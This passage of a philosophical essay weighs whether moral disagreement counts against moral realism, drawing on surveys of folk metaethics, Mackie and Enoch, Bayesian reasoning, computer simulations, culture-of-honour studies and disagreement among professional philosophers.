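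The share of realists depends heavily on how the answers are scored. Participants who said that one of two people from the same culture was right then had to consider two people from different cultures, each of whom agreed with the majority at home. Only those who still said that one was right could count as realists. When Pölzler and Wright scored the first answer alone, as earlier researchers had done, the realist share for the particular statements rose from 11 to 40 per cent. Most of their tasks also offered four non-realist answers and only two realist ones, and none of the ten statements concerned murder or rape. For racial discrimination, 98 per cent of answers were non-realist, which is hard to reconcile with Goodwin and Darley's finding that 79 per cent of participants thought there could be a correct answer. Pölzler and Wright's statement was that such discrimination is *not* wrong,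 and the negative wording may have confused people.

Enoch's general reply to studies of this kind is that what matters is the commitments embedded in moral thought and practice, not the relativist remarks of college students. Wagner, Pölzler and Wright (2021) quote him in *Implicit Metaethical Intuitions*. To look for such commitments, they gave 213 people an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people sort words with two keys. In different rounds, moral words such as "injustice" and "being honest" shared a key with words for social conventions, personal preferences or science. People sorted faster when moral words shared a key with conventions or preferences than when they shared one with science.

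This is weak evidence about anyone's view of moral truth. Morality, manners and taste all concern how people live, while the science words included laboratory terms such as "conducting measurements", so participants may just have found the first three topics more alike. Wagner and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and two of their results give further reason to suspect it. Participants' sorting speeds did not correlate with what they said when asked directly. And they sorted even "rape" and "genocide" more easily with preferences and conventions than with science, although 67 per cent of direct answers about the wrongness of rape were realist.

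The direct questions in the same study are more informative. On average, 39 per cent of answers about morality were realist, compared with 16 per cent for conventions and 11 per cent for preferences. Only 22 per cent were realist on whether we have a duty to help the needy. But such questions produce noisy answers, even about science. In one task, participants could say that the answer to a question was "out there in the world", and they did so only 68 per cent of the time for the two scientific questions, one of which was whether the formula of water is H2O.

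Across these studies, people are most inclined to treat a moral question as factual when the act does serious harm and they expect everyone to condemn it. Pölzler and Wright's review also reports experiments in which telling people that a moral view is widely shared made them treat it as more objective. This is the cultural differences argument in reverse, since people took agreement as a sign of a fact. None of the experiments described so far covered killing animals for food. Because people openly disagree about it, the pattern suggests their answers would be closer to those on abortion than to those on bank robbery, but this is a guess without data.

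### Judging the other side

Whether people see a moral dispute as factual is also related to how they respond to their opponents. Beebe reports that Goodwin and Darley later found that people who saw a moral issue as more objective were more uncomfortable with those who disagreed. Uttich, Tsai and Lombrozo add in *Exploring Metaethical Commitments* that participants in that work judged people with opposing beliefs to be less moral.

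Viciana, Hannikainen and Gaitán Torres (2019), in *The dual nature of partisan prejudice*, looked for the same connection in politics. They contrast a disagreement over whether coriander tastes foul with one over whether God made the earth in six days, and suggest that people who see moral disputes as factual will regard their opponents much as they regard flat-earthers. They surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,051 Spanish voters on issues such as abortion and environmental standards, and asked whether two people who disagreed could both be right. Those who thought only one could be right tended to be more prejudiced against supporters of the party they liked least, even after controlling for how strongly they identified with their own party.

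A survey cannot show whether believing in moral realism makes people intolerant or the reverse. People who already despise their opponents may be more willing to call them mistaken, and Pölzler and Wright think each influences the other. Even if believing in realism did make people intolerant, that would not count against realism. Enoch makes this point himself, and adds that someone who thinks intolerance is wrong, whatever the intolerant believe, seems to be treating at least one moral claim as objective.

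### What such answers can show

The findings bear most directly on what moral words mean. If a word's meaning depends on how competent speakers use it, what speakers think they are saying is evidence of that meaning. About three quarters of the answers in Pölzler and Wright's study treated moral sentences as capable of being true or false, which supports cognitivism over expressivism. Critics reply that a quick questionnaire measures first reactions, whereas a theory of meaning needs the considered judgements of people who use the words well. Training participants helps to meet that objection, but they may then have learned their answers from the researchers.

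The variation between issues suggests that moral sentences may not all work in the same way, a possibility that philosophers on both sides have usually ignored. The same person may be trying to state a mind-independent fact when she calls murder wrong, but reporting a local standard or expressing an attitude when she says it is wrong to smoke in public. A vegetarian and her neighbour could even mean different sorts of thing when they argue about whether eating bacon is wrong.

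But none of this can show whether there are moral facts. Even if everyone used "wrong" to describe a mind-independent property, error theorists could still say that nothing has that property. And moral facts might exist even if nobody used moral words to describe them. In Goodwin and Darley's second experiment, 15 per cent of participants said that there could be no correct answer about whether the earth is at the centre of the universe, but astronomers would not treat that as evidence about the earth.

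The realist's initial advantage depends on moral questions seeming factual to people, and only some of them do. Most people treat the wrongness of killing a healthy child for its looks as a fact that anyone who disagrees has missed, but far fewer treat their views on abortion that way. If appearances count as evidence at all, they therefore give the realist an advantage for some moral judgements, but not for morality as a whole.

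## Are there moral facts behind moral disagreement?

Mackie tried to overcome this advantage in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977), where one of his arguments starts from moral disagreement. He called it the argument from relativity, a misleading name because he was an error theorist, not a relativist.

### Ways of life

Mackie granted that scientists disagree too, but he thought their disagreements, unlike moral ones, arise from "speculative inferences or explanatory hypotheses based on inadequate evidence" (quoted in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Mackie's "Moral Skepticism"*). The quarrel between Newton's followers and Cassini's, which arose from a slight surveying error, fits this description.

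Mackie argued that moral disagreement reflects people's different ways of life. He thought, for example, that people approve of monogamy mainly because they live in a monogamous society, rather than organising their society that way because they have concluded that monogamy is right. Richard Joyce spells out the alternative in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mackie's arguments for the moral error theory*: there is a fact about how many spouses a person may have, which one culture discovered and another missed. It seems likelier that monogamy developed in one place and not in another, for whatever anthropological reasons, and that approval followed.

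Eating meat looks similar. Most people who see nothing wrong with killing pigs for bacon were eating bacon years before they could have considered whether that was wrong.

Mackie's argument is usually read as an inference to the best explanation, in which we accept a hypothesis because it explains the evidence better than its rivals do:

1. People disagree widely and deeply about morality, both between societies and within them.
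2. The best explanation is that moral opinions reflect ways of life, and not a moral reality that some people perceive better than others.
3. So moral opinions probably reflect ways of life, and not a moral reality.

Unlike the cultural differences argument, Mackie's argument does not assume that disagreement rules out facts, so the flat earth example does not refute it. The dispute over the earth's shape even helps Mackie a little, because it shows how a disagreement can go when there is a fact and people merely lack evidence.

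But the third step is about opinions, whereas Mackie wanted to conclude that there are no moral facts. Folke Tersman, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on moral disagreement, points out that the appeal to ways of life is neutral on whether there are any. People could approve of monogamy because they grew up with it whether or not monogamy is right. The best explanation of moral disagreement may therefore not require moral facts, but that doesn't mean it rules them out.

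The weaker claim could still damage realism by removing some of its support. Most people today believe that the earth is round because a teacher told them. If we trace that belief back through teachers and textbooks, we eventually reach surveyors whose measurements depended on the earth's actual shape. If Mackie is right, we could trace approval of monogamy back as far as we liked without reaching a fact about how people ought to marry.

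Tersman suggests that the appeal to ways of life could be part of a broader theory that also explains why people have come to agree on some questions, such as slavery, and why they form moral convictions at all. Realists could then no longer cite growing agreement as evidence for their view. The theory would also support the American philosopher Gilbert Harman, who argued that we should not believe in moral facts because we do not need them to explain anything we observe. But disagreement would then be only a small part of the case against realism.

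In *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?*, Enoch (2008) concedes that realism is somewhat worse off if it cannot draw support from agreement. But he is a realist mainly because he thinks people cannot sincerely deliberate about what to do without believing that there are truths about what they should do. Mackie's argument is a bigger problem for realists who reject Enoch's.

### Ten arguments from disagreement

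Enoch distinguishes ten arguments from moral disagreement against moral realism. He suspects that the general idea that disagreement counts against realism seems plausible partly because people slide from one argument to another.

| Argument against realism | Enoch's answer |
|---|---|
| It is arrogant to call other cultures mistaken, so they are not mistaken | Arrogance may be a reason to keep quiet, but it is not evidence about what is true |
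| People disagree, so there is no truth | The conclusion does not follow |
| Moral truths would be self-evident, yet people disagree about them | Realists should deny that moral truths are self-evident |
| Ways of life explain disagreement better than moral facts do (Mackie) | Realists have good explanations of their own |
| Only wide agreement could justify realism, and there is none | Realism can have other support |
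| Societies that call very different acts "wrong" mean different things by the word | Realists need a theory of what "wrong" means whether or not people disagree |
| People have a duty only if it could motivate them, and different things motivate different people | Only someone already suspicious of realism has reason to accept the first part |
| There is no method for settling moral disputes | There are many methods, and the lack of an agreed one is just another disagreement |
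| Two people could disagree without either of them reasoning badly | A realist can treat the disagreement itself as a sign that one of them has gone wrong |
| Nobody could ever know which side is right | This is a serious problem, but it does not depend on disagreement |

He adds that philosophers disagree about realism too, so some of these arguments may undermine themselves. He grants that Mackie's argument has some force and makes three replies to it.

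The first reply is that disagreement may not need explaining. Given how badly people reason, perhaps we should expect them to disagree and be surprised only when they agree. Enoch rightly does not rely on this reply. Moral opinions cluster by society, so where a woman was born is a fair guide to what she thinks of polygamy. This clustering needs an explanation even if disagreement in general does not.

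His second reply is that less of the disagreement is moral than it seems. The Greeks and the Callatians may both have thought they owed respect to the dead but differed over what happens to people after death. Two societies that treat the elderly differently may be applying the same principle in very different circumstances, in which case they do not disagree. But Enoch doubts that all moral disagreement would disappear if people had the same non-moral beliefs. He ridicules the idea that a Nazi would join the human rights movement once someone had taught him that Jews feel pain and humiliation just as Aryans do. Smyth's *Moral disagreement and non-moral ignorance* (2019) goes further and argues that non-moral ignorance almost never explains the disagreements that should worry a realist.

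### Self-interest

Enoch's third reply is that realists can explain the remaining disagreement at least as well as Mackie can. Moral questions are complicated, people reason carelessly, and many cannot or will not imagine themselves in someone else's position. The explanation Enoch emphasizes most is self-interest.

His example is the view of the philosophers Peter Singer and Peter Unger that we should give almost all our money to famine relief and that failing to do so is nearly as bad as murder. Hardly anyone agrees. If Singer and Unger are right, anyone who admitted it would have to give up nearly everything they owned or accept that they were a terrible person. People avoid both by not seeing the truth, which would explain why so few agree.

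Because people have different interests, self-interest leads them to different mistakes. Enoch says it would have been surprising if the American South had thought slavery wrong and the North had seen nothing wrong with it. Self-interest can also explain the pattern that impressed Mackie, because most people would rather not overturn their whole way of life and so have a motive to approve of it. A farmer who decided that it was wrong to kill pigs would lose his living, and his customers would have to stop eating pork or think worse of themselves for eating it.

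Nobody's way of life depends on whether a mathematical conjecture is true or what a subatomic particle is like, and people argue about such things less than about morality. If self-interest explains the difference, factual questions should also become contentious when people have a stake in the answer. Enoch thinks they do, and mentions creationists' religious commitments and the interests of social classes in economics. Flat-earthers whose identity is tied to their belief are another example.

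But the French quarrel over the earth's shape suggests that self-interest is not the whole explanation. The astronomers had reputations to protect, yet new measurements soon ended the quarrel. Self-interest can explain why people resist an answer, but not why so few moral disputes have ended this way. Enoch allows that an explanation of why people disagree may not also explain why they have no way of settling the matter.

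The explanation also fits badly when people argue against their own interest. Singer and Unger do this, since their own principle would require them to give away their money too. So does a rich man who campaigns for higher taxes on the rich, or a vegetarian who loves bacon. Enoch replies that people's views on controversial moral questions usually match their interests, but he supports this with examples and gives no data on how often it happens. In some disputes, people on both sides have much the same stake. Few people who argue about capital punishment expect to be tried for a capital crime, and two healthy people of the same age and income can disagree about euthanasia.

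A defender of the explanation can count more things as interests, such as the approval of friends or the wish to think well of oneself. The vegetarian then has a motive too, because after ten years without meat she would not want to learn that giving it up was unnecessary. This covers more cases but predicts less, since almost any opinion serves some interest of its holder. It also brings the explanation close to Mackie's, since Enoch says that cultures and ways of life can distort moral beliefs much as self-interest does. He and Mackie would then disagree mainly about whether there is a moral truth to distort. The fact that interests shape opinions cannot settle that question, and Enoch does not claim that it can. An opponent of realism could say that interests shape social conventions and that these conventions are all that makes moral claims true.

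Smyth argues that a realist can easily explain why people in general disagree about morality, but also has to explain why other people disagree with her. If self-interest distorts everyone's moral beliefs, it distorts hers, and she needs some reason to think that she formed her own more reliably. The vegetarian might point out that her view requires her to give something up, while her neighbour's suits him. That gives her some reason to suspect him of bias, but it is weak evidence that she is right, because people have made great sacrifices for false beliefs. Enoch says that we can avoid scepticism if the distortion is not too strong, but a weaker distortion also explains less of the disagreement.

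### What would moral facts lead us to expect?

Mackie's argument assumes that people would agree more than they do if there were moral facts. But there can be facts that nobody can find out, so, as Tersman explains, the argument needs a further premise connecting moral facts to what people believe. The British philosopher David Wiggins supplied one: "If X is true, then X will under favourable circumstances command convergence." If moral truths are accessible in this way, people who inquire under good conditions should come to agree about them, and lasting disagreement among such people is evidence against realism.

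A realist can reject the premise. *Truth, Marks of Truth, and Conditionals* (2022) casts doubt on Wiggins's claim that convergence is a mark of truth. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* notes that realism does not strictly require that anyone can know moral truths, although most realists believe that people can know some. But Enoch calls moral facts that nobody can reach "a very small comfort for the realist". A realist who gave up moral knowledge altogether could not claim to know that slavery was wrong, and convictions like that lead many people to realism.

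Most realists therefore defend a claim in between, such as that people can come to know some moral facts under good conditions. Many actual disputes are then weak evidence against realism, because the people involved are badly informed or biased. Disagreement among moral philosophers is harder to dismiss. In *Moral Realism and Expert Disagreement*, Singh (2020) finds their long-standing disagreement a more compelling challenge than disagreement among the public, but rejects the anti-realist explanation of it. Tersman suggests that realists could answer that philosophers mostly disagree about very general theories, and that we may be unable to know the truth about those. But philosophers also disagree about particular questions, such as whether it is wrong to eat meat.

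In *A computer simulation of the argument from disagreement*, Gustafsson and Peterson (2010) tried to work out how much agreement moral facts would produce. They represented each person's opinion of a practice such as abortion as a number from 0, for complete condemnation, to 1, for the highest praise. In each round, the simulated people moved slightly towards others whose opinions were close to their own. They also moved towards the views of authorities such as churches, political upheavals shifted their opinions, and some opinions changed at random. Under these conditions the group never reached agreement.

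Gustafsson and Peterson then added a moral fact, represented by a fixed number that pulled everyone's opinion toward it in every round. When it had as much influence as a single authority, the group soon agreed. They calculated that if a round stands for a month of debate, people would have settled the question of abortion within a few years. They concluded that Mackie's argument deserves to be taken more seriously.

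Most of this result comes from the assumption that the truth steadily attracts everyone. If a person listens to nobody else but moves 1 per cent of the remaining distance towards the truth in each round, less than 1 per cent of the original distance (0.99⁵⁰⁰) is left after 500 rounds. A realist who thinks that self-interest blinds some people to the truth can deny that the truth attracts everyone. But the result may still follow, because in a similar model where the truth attracts only half the group, that half can draw the others towards it if people listen to a wide enough range of opinions.

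Vallinder and Olsson (2013), in *Do computer simulations support the Argument from Disagreement?*, object that the result depends on the choice of model. In the model they used, Laputa, people also adjust how much they trust one another. When someone hears an unexpected claim from a source they distrust, they become more confident of the opposite. Their simulations gave Mackie's argument considerably less support.

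### Questions without answers

A realist can also say that some moral questions have no determinate answer. There is no exact number of grains at which sand becomes a heap, and "wrong" may have borderline cases too. Or a question may involve two values that nobody can weigh against each other. Realism is a view about only some moral claims, so a realist could hold that torturing a pig for fun is definitely wrong, but that there is no answer to whether killing one painlessly after a good life is wrong.

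Enoch doubts that this explains much. If there is no answer about abortion, then both the campaigners who think it definitely permissible and those who think it definitely wrong are mistaken. The realist then has to explain how both sides could be in error, instead of just one.

This objection is not decisive, because both sides could naturally but mistakenly assume that every moral question has an answer. Upbringing or self-interest could then determine which answer each side prefers. Enoch raises another objection that is harder to answer. If indeterminacy explained most serious moral disputes, most of the questions people care about would have no answer, and the realist would be left with very few moral truths. Tersman adds that careful thinkers should be able to recognise a borderline case and stop arguing about it, but the fiercest disputes among such thinkers are often about cases that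 do not look borderline. Indeterminacy may explain some disagreements, but a realist who thinks there is a truth about whether killing animals for food is wrong cannot use it to explain why people disagree about that.

### How much should disagreement count?

Enoch points out that people's other reasons for or against realism affect which explanation of disagreement they should find best. Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, makes it possible to show how this works. The odds on realism after considering disagreement equal the odds before, multiplied by

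P(persistent disagreement, if realism is true) ÷ P(persistent disagreement, if realism is false).

The first of these probabilities depends on how easily people could discover the moral facts. In the following example, all the figures in the first two columns are invented. A woman starts by giving realism a probability of 50 per cent, which she divides between three versions. She does not think disagreement would be certain without moral facts, because shared needs might have led people to agree anyway.

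| Hypothesis | Probability before | Chance of persistent disagreement | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral facts exist and are easy to discover | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Moral facts exist, but ignorance and bias often hide them | 30% | 60% | 27% |
| Moral facts exist, but nobody can know them | 10% | 80% | 12% |
| There are no mind-independent moral facts | 50% | 80% | 60% |

Each figure in the last column is the product of the first two figures in its row, divided by the sum of the four products, which is 0.67. In the second row, for instance, 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, and 0.18 ÷ 0.67 is about 27 per cent.

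Her confidence in realism falls only modestly, from 50 to 40 per cent. But she now gives the optimistic version almost no probability, while the version realists like least, in which nobody can know the moral facts, has become slightly more probable. Her confidence in realism would have dropped to 11 per cent if she had first put the whole 50 per cent on the optimistic version, and would not have changed if she had put it all on unknowable facts. If her other reasons had made her 90 per cent confident in realism, divided among the versions in the same proportions, she would still be 86 per cent confident.

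She should not repeat the calculation for abortion, euthanasia and eating meat as though each dispute were separate evidence. The same biases and upbringing affect all three, so if one dispute persists, the others probably will too.

In *The Argument from Agreement*, Sauer (2019) argues that if there were mind-independent moral facts, we should expect a lot of moral disagreement. He claims that there is not much, and concludes that realism is false. A critic of realism cannot combine this argument with Mackie's, which assumes that realism predicts little disagreement and that people disagree a lot.

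For most realists, the 60 per cent in the second row matters most. It is plausible as long as the people who disagree are ignorant or biased, but it would have to be much lower if they still disagreed once they were informed and unbiased.

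## Would people who agreed on all the other facts still disagree morally?

Two surveyors with the same star readings and ground measurements should calculate the same length for a degree of latitude. If they don't, one of them has made a mistake, and checking the work should reveal it, as it did when Cassini's son remeasured the line through France. But an argument about killing pigs might continue even if both sides had all the non-moral facts and reasoned without error.

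Moral disagreement that persisted among people who agreed on all the other facts would be radical, and realists tend to admit that such disagreement troubles them most. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts disagreement as radical if it would persist in the most favourable circumstances human inquirers could hope to achieve, which fall short of knowing everything. Realists usually reply by doubting that many actual disputes would survive in those circumstances.

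### Cameras and keys

The British philosopher Crispin Wright makes the contrast precise in *Truth in Ethics* (1995). If two cameras take incompatible pictures of the same scene, he writes, then one of them is faulty or someone used it badly. Similarly, when two people's beliefs about an independent reality conflict, at least one of those people must have a defect or have formed the belief badly.

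Wright calls this condition cognitive command. A subject meets it if any disagreement about the subject must involve a cognitive shortcoming, meaning that someone lacks information or mishandles it. He allowed exceptions, which Davis quotes in *Faultless disagreement, cognitive command, and epistemic peers* (2015), for cases where the disputed statement is vague, the standards for accepting it are vague, or people differ in how much evidence they want before they believe anything.

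These exceptions apply even to disagreements about the earth's shape. One person may call the earth round and another may deny it because the earth is flattened at the poles, and neither is mistaken, because "round" is vague. In 1737 a bold academician could have accepted the Lapland result while a cautious one waited for the measurements from Peru. Apart from such cases, anyone who disagrees with a well-informed surveyor lacks information or has mishandled it.

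Wright agrees that confusion, ignorance and prejudice lie behind many moral disputes. But for morality to have cognitive command, some such defect *has* to be present, and he thinks a realist will find that hard to show. He lists suicide, sexual morality and the moral status of animals among the subjects on which people may disagree without a defect on either side.

A realist could say that whoever is wrong about pigs has a shortcoming, a lack of moral insight. But the only sign of this defect is the disputed opinion itself. Someone could equally posit a faculty for detecting what is objectively funny and say that it is faulty in everyone who doesn't find a joke funny. The fault in Cassini's survey, by contrast, was found without positing a special ability. Wright at first answered that we should not posit a faculty of moral intuition unless we need it to explain our moral practice, though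 Davis reports that he later dropped this answer. William Tolhurst, who argued for moral scepticism from the mere possibility of radical disagreement, thought a special ability to detect moral truth was the realist's best way out, but one with serious drawbacks.

Davis thinks that even if cognitive command fails in ethics, one side of a moral disagreement could still be right. On the view he calls divergentism, two people can have all the relevant information and the same standards and still disagree without either being at fault, although only one of them is right. Wright once held this view but gave it up for relativism. Divergentism offers a realist less than it seems to, because Davis has in mind subjects whose truths do not depend on anything independent of us and our practices. When the truth does depend on something independent of us, as with life on Mars, he finds it hard to imagine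 people disagreeing once they had all the information.

A single possible dispute in which nobody is at fault would show that ethics lacks cognitive command. But it is hard to tell by reflection alone whether such a dispute is possible. If a critic describes two faultless people who disagree about pigs, a realist will say that the description leaves out somebody's mistake. Actual disputes are therefore the best evidence available.

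### Grandmothers and parkas

Many apparent moral disputes are really about non-moral facts. James Rachels imagines a poor society whose members will not eat cows even when food is short, because they believe that human souls enter animals after death and that a cow may be somebody's grandmother. We also think it is wrong to eat one's grandmother, so we disagree with them only about whether the cow is one.

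Their other example is real. Explorers reported that Inuit families often killed healthy newborn babies, especially girls. One explorer, Knud Rasmussen, met a woman who had borne 20 children and killed 10 of them at birth. Rachels explains the practice by the conditions these families lived in, rather than by parents caring less for their children than American parents do. A mother nursed each child for about four years and could carry only one in her parka as the family moved in search of food. Hunting killed so many men that, by one estimate, a group that spared its girls would have had about three women for every two men who could provide food. Parents also tried to have a baby adopted before they considered killing it.

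A change of belief would end the dispute about cows. In the Inuit case, the difference comes from circumstances, since the same concern for one's children can lead to different acts where there isn't enough food. But explaining why people do something doesn't show that everyone who understood the explanation would judge the act alike. A person could know all about the parka and the years of nursing and still think it wrong to kill a healthy baby, and Rachels gives no evidence that Americans who learned these facts would change their minds. He also made up the society that spares its cows, so that example shows how a moral dispute can end but not how often this happens.

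### Birds on a string

The American philosopher Richard Brandt looked for a moral disagreement that would remain even if both sides agreed on the non-moral facts. Anthropologists in his day seldom recorded how far a moral difference depended on non-moral beliefs, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology*, so Brandt did his own fieldwork among the Hopi people of the American Southwest and published the results in 1954. Hopi children sometimes caught birds, tied them to strings and played with them so roughly that few lived long. One informant said that nobody objected.

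Brandt then checked for non-moral beliefs that could explain this. His informants did not think that animals feel no pain, and they did not expect the birds to be rewarded in an afterlife. He concluded that the Hopi and white Americans had a "basic difference of attitude" towards the suffering of animals.

Michele Moody-Adams objects that a practice gets its meaning from the culture around it, so we cannot be sure that a Hopi and an outsider are judging the same thing. This problem did arise in the experiments with the Mamilons and the Pentars, where many people who looked like relativists had assumed that the two judges had different acts in mind. But Sousa and colleagues reduced the problem by asking better questions, and an anthropologist can do the same. John Doris and colleagues, who wrote the encyclopaedia entry, add that if the difficulty were as bad as Moody-Adams thinks, realists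 couldn't show that cultures agree either.

A more serious weakness is that Brandt's example is weak evidence about considered judgement. Adults may allow a children's game without thinking about it, and might not defend it if they did. Outsiders were not necessarily more consistent either, since someone upset about the birds might still have gone fishing for fun.

### Insults in a corridor

Doris, with Alexandra Plakias and Stephen Stich, relies on a case where the two sides share a country and a language. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen argue that white men in the American South inherited a culture of honour, in which a man who lets an insult pass loses standing. Many early settlers came from parts of Britain where people lived by herding. Thieves can drive a herd away, and where the law is weak, a herder's reputation for violence protects him.

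According to crime figures, white men in the South commit more homicides arising from arguments than white men in the North, but not more during robberies or burglaries. In national surveys, southern white men were no more likely to endorse violence in general, but they were more likely to approve of a man punching a drunk who had bumped into him and his wife.

Cohen, Nisbett and colleagues tested for the difference in three laboratory experiments with 83, 173 and 148 white male students at the University of Michigan (*Insult, Aggression, and the Southern Culture of Honor*, 1996). They sent each student down a narrow corridor. In the insult condition, a member of the research team working at a filing cabinet bumped into him with a shoulder and called him an "asshole". The other students walked down the corridor undisturbed.

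| Measure | Insulted southerners | Other southerners | Insulted northerners | Other northerners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a violent or threatening ending to a story about a man who keeps making passes at another man's fiancée | 75% | 20% | 41% | 55% |
| Rise in cortisol, a stress hormone | 79% | 42% | 33% | 39% |
| Rise in testosterone | 12% | 4% | 6% | 4% |
| How domineering the student seemed to a man he met afterwards (higher means more) | 3.90 | 2.95 | 3.61 | 3.35 |

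In the third experiment, a man who was six foot three and weighed 250 pounds also walked down the middle of the corridor, where there was room for only one person to pass. Southerners who had not been insulted stepped aside when he was about nine feet away, but those who had been insulted waited until he was about three feet away. The insult had little effect on northerners.

Many of the other measures showed no such effect. Insulted southerners were no more likely to turn word fragments into violent words, see anger in photographs of faces, volunteer for stronger electric shocks or boast about their drinking and fast driving. In the first experiment they looked somewhat angrier than insulted northerners, but the difference could easily have been due to chance, and the later experiments gave inconsistent results about emotion. Replication Index's *Social Psychology Textbook audiT* (2019)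 complains that a textbook idealises the work by leaving out these mixed results. The omission matters because researchers who measure many things will find some differences by chance.

Even if every positive result is sound, a rise in cortisol doesn't show what a man thinks is right, because he can be furious about an insult and still believe that he ought to walk away. The field studies come closer to measuring moral judgement. In one, reported in *Field Experiments Examining the Culture of Honor*, Nisbett and Cohen sent employers across the country a letter from an invented job applicant, a hard-working man of 27 with one conviction. In one version he had killed a man who boasted in a bar of sleeping with the applicant's fiancée and challenged him to step outside. In the other he had stolen cars when his family needed money. Among 112 replies, southern employers were more sympathetic to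 the killer than northern ones were, but no more sympathetic to the thief. One southerner wrote that "anyone could probably be in the situation you were in".

Doris and colleagues argue that the realist's usual explanations don't explain this difference. Self-interest doesn't, because the southern employers sympathized with a stranger from Michigan. Ignorance doesn't seem to either, since people in both regions can agree about what the dead man did and that he meant it as an insult. And nobody has produced evidence that southerners reason worse than northerners.

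Ben Fraser and Marc Hauser reply that people in the two regions may not disagree at all. People in both may disapprove of killing a man over an insult, but more strongly in the North. The letters don't rule this out, because an employer can forgive an applicant without thinking that what he did was right.

A realist might also look harder for a non-moral disagreement. Someone who believes that backing down once will make them a victim again, and that the police won't help, has a practical reason to fight that another person may lack. Doris and colleagues accept that southerners who vividly grasped how much violence the code causes might abandon it. But they point out that others might still prefer death to dishonour, and they think a realist who predicts a change of mind should supply the evidence.

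Other critics say that neither side has reflected enough. They recommend reflective equilibrium, a method in which people adjust their general principles and their judgements about particular cases until the two fit together. Few of the employers who answered the letter are likely to have done this. But according to *The Argument From Moral Disagreement* (2023), a doctoral dissertation from the University of Notre Dame, the method probably does not bring people to agree. If it would do so only under idealised conditions, the realist can still defend the existence of moral truths, but only in a way that leaves us unable to reach them.

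People also disagree about what counts as a shortcoming. They often treat anger's influence on a judgement as a distortion, but some philosophers think emotions can help us see what matters. If they are right, the southerner's anger at an insult might be a response to something the northerner has missed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reasonably concludes that confident estimates of how much disagreement is radical are premature until philosophers settle such questions.

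*What Should Realists Say About Honor Cultures?* argues that codes of honour are rules for competing over prestige, not a way to deter thieves. On this account, honour cultures differ from liberal ones more deeply than Nisbett and Cohen supposed. Yet the paper draws a conclusion friendly to realism, that there may be more than one sound set of moral principles, because the principles of honour have lasting appeal and are plausible in some settings. The two regions could then each be partly right, but this would not help resolve a dispute over whether a particular killing was wrong.

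### Omissions and accidents

Fraser and Hauser think a study by Linda Abarbanell and Hauser (2010) gives a better example of moral disagreement. Most people in Western samples, and urban Maya in the Mexican state of Chiapas, judge it worse to cause a harm by acting than to let the same harm happen. Rural Maya there make no such distinction. By their standard, a farmer who lets a neighbour's pig drown when he could easily have saved it would be as much at fault as one who pushes it into the water.

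Clark Barrett and colleagues (2016) studied how much it matters to people in ten societies whether someone meant to do what he did. Eight of the societies were small traditional communities and two were Western, one urban and one rural. Intent mattered a great deal in some, including both Western ones, but made little or no difference in others.

These differences are hard to explain by self-interest, because nobody obviously gains by ignoring intentions in general. They also concern a principle that affects judgements of all kinds of act, so they are harder to dismiss as local custom. But a non-moral belief could still explain them. For example, people who think nobody can know what is in another person's mind may judge only by results, because results are all they can see.

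To test this directly, researchers would take two groups who disagree morally, find out what each believes about the non-moral facts, correct any errors, give them time to argue, and then ask them the moral question again. Brandt's interviews covered only part of this, and the honour studies were not tests of this kind. They make it plausible that some moral disagreement would survive such a test, but they do not come close to measuring how much.

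### The best-informed disputants

Moral philosophers have already done much of what such a test would require, since they know each other's arguments and have had years to think about them. In the National Humanities Center's *Moral Skepticism and Moral Disagreement*, Brian Leiter argues that their failure to agree is evidence against moral facts, an idea he credits to Friedrich Nietzsche. He writes that philosophers have not agreed on a single fundamental principle of morality in more than two thousand years. Utilitarians, who judge acts by their effects on welfare, and followers of Kant have been refining their theories for over two centuries without converting one another.

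Leiter doesn't find it credible that ignorance, irrationality or partiality could explain why moral philosophers disagree, since they devoted their lives to these questions and many in the past were too rich to worry about making a living. He thinks instead that a moral theory meets the psychological needs of the philosopher who holds it. Because those needs differ, every theory will appeal to somebody. His explanation is like Mackie's, but it appeals to differences between individuals' needs rather than between ways of life.

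A survey of 1,972 professional philosophers that David Bourget and David Chalmers published in 2014 supports this description. Singh reports that 25.9 per cent favoured deontology (which is built on duties), 23.6 per cent consequentialism (which judges acts by their results) and 18.2 per cent virtue ethics (which starts from good character). The remaining 32.3 per cent gave another answer.

Ralph Wedgwood, replying to Leiter, doubts that these philosophers disagree as much as they seem to. Suppose a philosopher gives one theory a 40 per cent chance of being true and each of two rivals 30 per cent. She may spend her career defending the first, although she thinks it is probably false, and a colleague who defends a rival may assign almost the same probabilities. Wedgwood also says that moral philosophers agree about nearly all concrete cases, such as keeping promises and not torturing people,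 and differ over little except puzzles about runaway trolleys. He overstates the agreement, because they also differ over abortion, euthanasia and eating meat.

On contested questions like these, Sarah McGrath (2008) argues that you do not know something if another person denies it and you have no more reason to think they are wrong than that you are. If philosophers are fairly evenly split over eating meat, neither a vegetarian nor her opponent knows who is right. Even if this argument succeeds, there could still be moral facts, since it concerns only what people know at present. It also depends on the split being fairly even, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Boespflug (2025) for evidence that several debates in applied ethics have a clear majority position. But a majority is weaker evidence if its members all learned the subject from the same teachers, and even a clear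 majority falls far short of astronomers' agreement about the shape of the earth.

Philosophers also disagree about much besides morality. In Bourget and Chalmers's survey, at least half of respondents chose the same answer on only 14 of the 30 questions. If disagreement among experts shows there are no moral facts, it seems to show there are no facts about knowledge or the nature of time either. Leiter is willing to accept much of this. Singh replies that experts also disagree about moral realism, so the same reasoning would imply there is no fact about whether moral realism is false.

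Leiter answers that we have to look for the best explanation of each disagreement separately. If philosophers keep disputing his argument, he suspects it will be because people who make their living from moral theory do not want to hear that it has no subject matter. But this answer weakens his own case, because if a philosopher's livelihood can distort her view of metaethics, it can presumably distort her view of ethics too, and the long dispute between Kantians and utilitarians may not be free of partiality.

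There is experimental evidence that philosophers are not ideal judges. Singh cites a study by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman in which the order of moral puzzles swayed philosophers' judgements much as it swayed other people's. This makes it less likely that philosophers' disagreements are radical, but a realist who uses the point has to say who is better placed to find out the moral truth than the people who have studied the questions longest.

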